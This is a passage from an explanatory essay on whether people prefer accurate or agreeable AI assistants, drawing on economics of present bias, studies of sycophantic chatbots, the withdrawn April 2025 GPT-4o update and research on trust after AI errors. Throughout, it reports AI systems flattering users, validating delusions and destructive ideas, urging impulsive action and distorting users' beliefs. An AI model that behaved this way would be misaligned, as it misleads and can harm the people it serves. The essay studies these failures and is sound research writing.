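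Someone who declines a test may be consistent. If not knowing brings years of comfort, they may turn down a test next month as firmly as one today. O'Donoghue and Rabin list the pleasure or dread people feel about the future among the things researchers have confused with present bias.

Other people fail to get information mainly because collecting it is a nuisance. Rebecca Thornton offered people small cash rewards for picking up their HIV test results and varied how far they had to travel. Laibson cites this work as evidence about small immediate rewards and inconveniences. Anyone who picks up their results because of a small reward or a shorter trip was not determined to avoid them.

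Readers of political news face a similar choice between accuracy and comfort. In *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?* (2022), Felix Chopra, Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth offered American Democrats a newsletter, with or without fact-checking. When the stories came from a source on their own side, fact-checking made people see the newsletter as more accurate but hardly changed overall demand, though demand rose among moderates and fell among people with strong views. When the stories came from a source on the other side, fact-checking raised demand.

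These readers knew that fact-checking improved accuracy, so a low detection rate can't explain why many of them didn't want it. Some cared less about accuracy than about whatever they feared fact-checking would take away. In a later study, the same economists found that voters wanted less news from an outlet biased against their side, but not from one biased towards it.

None of these readers chose a particular story they knew to be false. A falsehood gives little comfort to someone who fully recognises it. But people can choose a source that tends to tell them what they hope to hear, and avoid finding out which parts are wrong. Someone who regularly uses a flattering assistant may be doing the same.

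### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in the United States, most of whom discussed personal problems with an AI. The researchers used different instructions to create versions of one OpenAI model, GPT-4o. A sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, and a neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the studies also included a challenging version that questioned the user's reasoning.

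In the first study, before any conversation, 228 people said what kinds of support they would want. Some imagined talking to a person close to them and others to an AI. Emotional support and validation mattered much less to those who imagined an AI, while practical advice mattered about equally to both groups. In the second study, 391 other people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral version. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support and validation but not for practical advice, so its advantage was in the kinds of support that people in the first study had considered less important from an AI.

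In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

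The studies involved different people and different questions, so they don't show that people ask for advice beforehand and then choose validation. Someone may want less comfort from a chatbot than from a friend and still want a good deal of it. A direct test would be to describe the three versions to people, ask which one they want, let them try all three, and then ask again.

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about questionable behaviour by the user, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People in the sycophantic group consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to follow the advice than people in the other AI groups. By the end, they were nearly as likely to turn to their AI for advice as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with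 their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

Three weeks of use did not turn people against the sycophantic version. But they rated each conversation as soon as it ended, while the validation was still fresh. They would also have struggled to trace a small drop in satisfaction with their friends to a chatbot, and we don't know whether they would have accepted that drop if they had known about it. The researchers also varied how much the assistant affirmed users, not how truthful it was, and an assistant can affirm a sound decision without saying anything false.

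Feeling understood is rewarding right away, while advice mostly helps later, so the results are consistent with present bias. They are equally consistent with a lasting wish to feel understood.

The appeal of a friendly assistant can also fade even if the user learns nothing new. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) compared AI that tried to build a relationship with the user with AI that avoided doing so. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking AI 11 percentage points more engaging, but the novelty wore off over the month. They never found it more helpful overall, and they liked a moderate amount of relationship-seeking better than a lot. If the writer's pleasure in praise fell from 5 to 3 in the same way, the writer would prefer the honest assistant even tonight.

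These ratings measure how much people like an assistant, which may differ from how much they want to use it. The party guest may keep eating chips long after they stop tasting good. A developer would have to track enjoyment and continued use separately to see whether this happens with chatbots.

Using an assistant may also change what people want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. The researchers acknowledged that this shift might reflect only the most recent experience, because participants chose immediately afterwards, so they added a month-long study of daily use in collaboration with OpenAI.

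### Which preference should count?

O'Donoghue and Rabin favour judging people's welfare by their long-run preferences, which means setting β to 1. By that standard, the praise in the worked case is worth −3 and the writer is better off with honesty. The writer would agree on any earlier day and wants praise only when it is available immediately. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise treat the preferences of the forward-looking system 2 as the user's actual preferences.

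People sometimes choose to limit their own later choices. Laibson cites an experiment in which 28.4 per cent of a Philippine bank's clients accepted an account that committed them to saving. In another, 11 per cent of smokers accepted an offer to stake their own money on quitting, knowing they would lose it if they failed a test after six months. Users who asked for an assistant they couldn't easily switch to flattery would be doing something similar. But most of the clients and smokers declined, and O'Donoghue and Rabin caution that people may make commitments for reasons other than present bias.

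The case for the preference of the moment begins with its belonging to the same person. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that a change can benefit a person's self at one time and harm their self at another, and economists have not agreed on how to settle such conflicts. The earlier self may also be wrong about what the later one will need. Someone who has just had terrible news may badly need comfort they would not have asked for a week earlier. Planning is also easy, because people can put *Schindler's List* in the queue without having to sit through it.

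A strong preference for the present isn't necessarily a mistake. Ericson and Laibson use the term "present-focused preferences" for a broader group, which includes people who neither contradict themselves over time nor want to restrict their future choices. A developer who overruled such people would replace their values with the developer's own.

Judgements in hindsight can be biased too, because people can overlook an earlier pleasure just as they can overlook a later harm when they give an immediate rating. Suppose the writer's pleasure in praise were worth 9 instead of 5. The writer would then choose praise both tonight and in advance, and its long-run value would still be positive, at 9 − 8 = 1. But if someone asks for a rating on the day the rejections arrive, the pleasure is over and the writer may think only of the harm of 8.

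A preference therefore doesn't deserve more weight just because it came later. In the three-week study, the later preferences favoured the sycophantic assistant, and using the assistant may have helped create those preferences. It makes more sense to trust what people want when they know the relevant facts and are not choosing an immediate reward. The case for this is strongest when people lacked information, since hardly anyone would defend a purchase that depended on a false belief about the television. It is weaker for present bias, where the person knew the facts and still wanted the comfort.

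One compromise would be to let users decide in advance how blunt an assistant should be, and to have any later change take effect after a short delay. The consumers in Laibson's model protect their savings similarly, by putting money into an asset that takes one period to sell. People who regularly wanted comfort could still have it, but they could not switch to it instantly.

### How to tell present bias from missing information

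An experiment would have to vary what people know separately from when they receive the answer. Researchers could recruit people who want feedback on their own work, such as a story or business plan, and have each choose between an encouraging assistant and a blunt one, then receive that assistant's feedback. Before people chose, the researchers would tell a random half, with examples, how often each assistant's praise is wrong. In both halves, they would have some people choose an assistant to reply at once and others choose one to reply in a week.

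The warning should describe the assistant's record instead of marking particular false sentences. People get little pleasure from praise they know is false, so marking it could remove the temptation that the experiment is meant to measure.

Suppose 60 per cent of the people without the warning choose the encouraging assistant, whether the reply comes tonight or next week. If they choose it only because they lack information, the warning should reduce that share by the same amount for both dates. Present bias would make the warning less effective for tonight's reply. If the share fell to 25 per cent for next week but only to 45 per cent for tonight, present bias would be the likely reason for the 20-point difference. The 25 per cent who still chose encouragement for next week may value it more than accuracy.

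A delay can also matter because people may doubt that a promised reply will arrive, or may need the feedback sooner. The researchers would therefore have to guarantee the reply and choose work that isn't due for several weeks. Delaying every reply wouldn't solve the problem, since it would remove the immediate pleasure and with it the present bias.

After the week, the researchers could let some people choose again just before their reply arrived. A switch to the encouraging assistant would suggest present bias, but their tastes might also have changed during the week. A second group should therefore choose again with another week still to wait. If only the first group switched, a general change in tastes could not explain it.

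## What people do after they discover an error

Someone who finds out an answer was wrong can complain, check the next answer, switch to another assistant or carry on as before. Their reaction ought to be better evidence of how much accuracy matters to them than a choice they made before they knew about the error. But the reaction also depends on their alternatives and how often they expect the assistant to be wrong again.

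### Ratings of conversations that went wrong

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, studied ratings from more than 500,000 conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could have distorted a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and for signs that this had happened, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude wrote for them.

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
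|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had adopted a value judgement that was not really their own | Well below average |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

Whether users discovered the error could explain why approval fell in some of these cases but not in others. A separate sample of 1.5 million conversations included users who had sent Claude's drafts to partners, relatives and people they were dating. Many regretted it at once, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". Some of the recipients had blocked or rejected them, so these users quickly learned that something had gone wrong. Other users had come to believe in conspiracies, such as coordinated surveillance by the police. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of these beliefs,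 but most still held them and had no reason to give a thumbs-down.

The researchers used regret as one of the signs of distorted actions and value judgements, which would by itself lower approval in those groups. Suppose 100 people send a message that Claude drafted. Seventy are happy with the result, and 90 per cent of them give a thumbs-up. Thirty regret sending it, and 10 per cent of them give a thumbs-up. Overall approval is 66 per cent. But if the researchers find all 30 people with regrets and only ten of the happy ones, approval among the cases they find is 30 per cent. A fairer test would include everyone who said they had sent the message, however they felt afterwards.

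The ratings are also limited because they come only from people who chose to give one, and each applies to a whole conversation. Nobody saw an alternative answer, so we don't know whether the users who adopted false beliefs would have preferred a correction. Users who regretted something but never returned to the conversation are missing too. Some of the regret had little to do with accuracy, since a message can feel inauthentic without containing a false statement.

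### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its tests. The model did well on most of the fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing the results. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how people used the model, and all of these seemed to show that users liked it. But OpenAI collected this data before users had much chance to learn whether the model's praise was reliable.

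OpenAI had also changed the training by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal, for the first time in this series of updates. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also give a thumbs-up to a flawed response.

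Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had no specific instruction to look for sycophancy, and no test measured it before release. OpenAI trusted the good results from users over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

After the release, many people publicly reported excessive flattery. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users found that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

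Perhaps users changed their minds as they saw more of the model's answers. A compliment on a business plan may look sincere, but it is worth much less to someone who has seen the same model praise every plan. Neither a rating of one answer nor a choice between two would reveal that pattern. In its first statement, quoted on a personal blog by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

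But the complaints may also have come from a minority who would have disliked the update from the start. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 1 per cent of them objected, that would be 5 million people, more than enough for a public outcry. In a test with 10,000 users, the same 1 per cent would be 100 people, and the average could still look good. OpenAI gave no figures for how many people complained, cancelled or switched to another assistant, so we can't tell from this episode what most users wanted.

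OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try a model before its release. These changes mostly supplement user approval with other kinds of evidence. The company still can't learn from them whether a user who approved of an answer later found it was wrong.

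### Trust after a visible mistake

Experiments can show how people react to an error they definitely know about. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw how accurate the model's predictions were for 15 students, some saw how accurate their own were, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whose predictions for ten more students would determine their pay.

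The model's predictions would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had seen no results, because they had seen its mistakes. Their confidence in it was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

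Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that could test it, even these people were clearly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its results. Pride in their own judgement can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's.

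These people had a financial reason to want accuracy, and many of them abandoned the more accurate source. Leaving it therefore doesn't show that they cared more about accuracy than the people who stayed. They seem to have misjudged which source would be more accurate in future. They may also have wanted more control. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

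Some forecasts will always be wrong, however, and people may be less forgiving when an assistant states a falsehood confidently. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, using a simulated AI that answered 60 invented questions and stated how confident it was in each answer. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth.

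In the control group, the AI was wrong about 30 per cent of the time, but it was usually less confident when it was wrong. People learned to use this and raised their bets. After the first ten answers, another group saw five in a row that were wrong but very confident. Their average bet afterwards was 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group. Five correct answers given with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less. So people tolerated a fair number of errors when low confidence gave them some warning.

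The loss of trust lasted longer than it needed to. In a second experiment, people who had seen the AI make five confident mistakes judged its last 20 answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the control group. But they still bet less on the AI, an average of 5.3 cents compared with the control group's 6.8.

### Following advice that has been wrong before

People can also react too little to errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot based on GPT-4.5. Each question had two possible answers. After each conversation, the students gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. Depending on the group, the chatbot gave correct advice on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth,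 it always argued against the student's original answer.

| The chatbot's first four pieces of advice | Students it persuaded on the fifth question |
|---|---|
| All right | 95% |
| Half right | 80% |
| All wrong | 61% |

About 40 per cent would have changed their answer by chance, because the researchers had picked a question each student was unsure about. The chatbot that had always been wrong still got significantly more students than that to change their answer. Its users knew about its errors, and rated how often it had said something incorrect at 5.6 out of 7.

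The students followed the unreliable chatbot more often when they knew less themselves. They felt sure about the first four questions, and by the fourth, the chatbot persuaded only 35 per cent of those it disagreed with. On the fifth question they had little idea of the answer, and 61 per cent gave in. The rules didn't allow them to look anything up, so they probably followed the chatbot because they had nothing better to go on, not because they had stopped caring about accuracy.

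People needed to learn the correct answers to recognise the unhelpful chatbot. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received this feedback followed a consistently helpful chatbot 67 per cent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, people followed the helpful one 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent, even after four conversations in which it made many false arguments. Some of the experiments ended with a question that people felt sure about, which probably explains why these figures are lower than those in the table.

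*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool after seeing it make errors. The researchers showed 577 Americans ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then named the most they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. A randomly drawn price decided whether they got to use it, so they had no reason to misstate their limit.

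| Failures in ten attempts | Value of a try if the success rate stayed the same | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The middle column is 50 cents multiplied by the success rate people had seen. It falls by 20 cents from the top row to the bottom, but the average offer falls by only 6 cents. People who had seen one failure offered far less than the tool seemed to be worth, while those who had seen five offered almost that much. People may have offered less because they doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool, or because they disliked gambling. Either would make the offers a poor measure of how much they minded the errors. Failures on easy diagrams, which might look more embarrassing, did not reduce offers significantly more than failures on hard ones.

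### After finding a fabrication

Outside the laboratory, most evidence on how people react to made-up facts is self-reported. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of participants said their experience of hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20 per cent reported a small loss of trust and 31 per cent a large one. Some kept using ChatGPT but more carefully, and one wondered about giving it up.

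People whose trust didn't change may still have minded the error. Some may have already expected hallucinations. One participant would never trust ChatGPT with important and complex questions, especially in fields they knew nothing about. A person like that can find a fabrication, change nothing, and still care a lot about accuracy. Some of those who lost trust apparently first heard of hallucinations during the survey, so their answers may reflect surprise that would wear off.

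*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, sorted people's comments about different kinds of error. After a hallucination, 17.5 per cent of comments expressed distrust and 15.5 per cent mentioned changing how the person would use AI. For ordinary factual errors, the figures were 9.2 and 8.7 per cent. People seem to object more to hallucinations than to ordinary factual errors. But people who say they will use AI differently may not do so, and others may change how they use it without mentioning it.

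Regret is also an unreliable sign that someone will leave. In *Guidance Source Matters*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) gave people suggestions for analysing an unfamiliar dataset. Everyone who asked for all ten suggestions got seven relevant and three irrelevant ones, but the researchers told some people that the suggestions came from an AI and others that they came from human analysts. People who thought the suggestions came from an AI reported more regret about relying on them, but also more benefit. The number of errors was the same, so their regret must have depended partly on what they thought of AI. Someone who regrets relying on a source but also sees a benefit may well come back to it.

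### Why markets punish only errors that surface

Even if people care about truth, competition may not reward truthful assistants. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) studied the same question for newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation* and showed how outlets can gain by telling readers what they already believe, even when readers want only accurate news.

Readers can't check most stories, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its reports seem plausible. Suppose they are 80 per cent sure that a new policy has reduced crime. Half of all outlets are good and report correctly 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are poor and are right only 50 per cent of the time. A good outlet will report that the policy worked with probability:

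0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The probability of reporting that the policy worked is 0.74 for a good outlet and 0.5 for a poor one. Readers who see this report should therefore raise their estimate that the outlet is good from 50 per cent to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or 60 per cent. If the outlet reports that the policy failed, their estimate should drop to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or 34 per cent.

Now suppose an editor has found out that the policy failed. The table shows how likely readers will think it is that the outlet is good:

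| | The truth stays hidden | The truth comes out |
|---|---|---|
| The outlet reports that the policy worked | 60% | 17% |
| The outlet reports that the policy failed | 34% | 64% |

An editor who cares only about reputation should publish the false report unless the truth has at least a 35 per cent chance of coming out. This example is simplified. In the full model, readers also allow for the outlet's temptation to slant its reports. The slant can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

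The readers in this example want a good news outlet, not comfort, and they draw sensible conclusions from what they know, but they still reward a falsehood. The success of an agreeable newspaper or assistant is therefore weak evidence that people prefer agreement to truth.

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant when readers get independent evidence about what happened. An assistant that calls a 4K television 8K runs some risk of a return and a complaint, but there is hardly any such risk in recommending a useless vitamin, which is a credence good. A company that responds only to complaints and cancellations would improve its answers about televisions and might leave its answers about vitamins unchanged.

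Competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce slant, because one outlet may expose another's mistakes. A person who asks two companies' assistants the same question gets some of this benefit. But if both models learned a falsehood from the same websites, their agreement will make the falsehood look more credible.

Users may discover too few errors to tell good assistants from bad ones. Suppose one assistant is wrong in 5 per cent of its answers and another in 10 per cent, and users discover one error in 20. Someone who asks each assistant ten questions a week would discover about 1.3 of the first one's errors in a year and 2.6 of the second's. About a third of the time, the user would by chance find no more errors from the worse assistant than from the better one, and would have no reason to switch.

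### What staying and leaving can reveal

Suppose an assistant would be worth 10 points to a user if it made no errors. The best alternative is worth 7, but switching would reduce that to 5, because the user would have to learn a new system and lose their saved conversations. The user will stay as long as errors lower the assistant's value to them by less than 5. Someone who loses 4 points to errors and someone who loses none will both stay, although the first minds the errors a good deal. Staying therefore shows, at most, an upper limit on how much the known errors matter to a user.

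Habit raises that limit further, since people may never consider an alternative. Someone who has discovered one error may still not know about 20 others, just as people in the three-week study of a sycophantic assistant may not have known what they might be losing by using it.

Researchers could make switching easier for a random half of users, for example by transferring their saved conversations to a rival assistant. If many more of that half left after learning of an error, that would mean inconvenience had been holding people back. Telling only some users about an error would also help, because a company needs to know how many would have left anyway.

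Leaving after an error is hard to interpret because a single error can be strong evidence about future ones. If half of all assistants get 2 per cent of answers wrong and the other half get 20 per cent wrong, a user whose first checked answer is false has a 91 per cent chance (0.20 / 0.22) of having one of the bad assistants, up from 50 per cent. Leaving is then reasonable even for someone who cares only moderately about accuracy. After 1,000 checked answers with 20 errors, leaving because of one more would be an overreaction, unless that error was unusually harmful.

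People who seem to be reacting to an error may be reacting to bad luck, since outcome bias could lead them to abandon an assistant whose advice was sound but turned out badly. Others may leave because a mistake embarrassed them in front of a colleague, and a rude reply might have annoyed them just as much. To find out whether users object to falsehood in particular, researchers would need to compare their reactions to false answers with their reactions to another equally memorable and harmful fault.

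Users who stay but start checking answers may reveal the most about what accuracy is worth to them. Suppose someone spends two minutes checking each answer about medicines and knows that about one in 20 is wrong. They spend 40 minutes for every error they catch, so avoiding one must be worth at least that much time to them. If the same person never checks answers about films, they presumably mind those errors less or expect fewer of them. This method can underestimate how much people care about accuracy, because those who don't check may lack the time or not know how. Someone who can't understand a medical journal may care as much about the dose as someone who looks it up.
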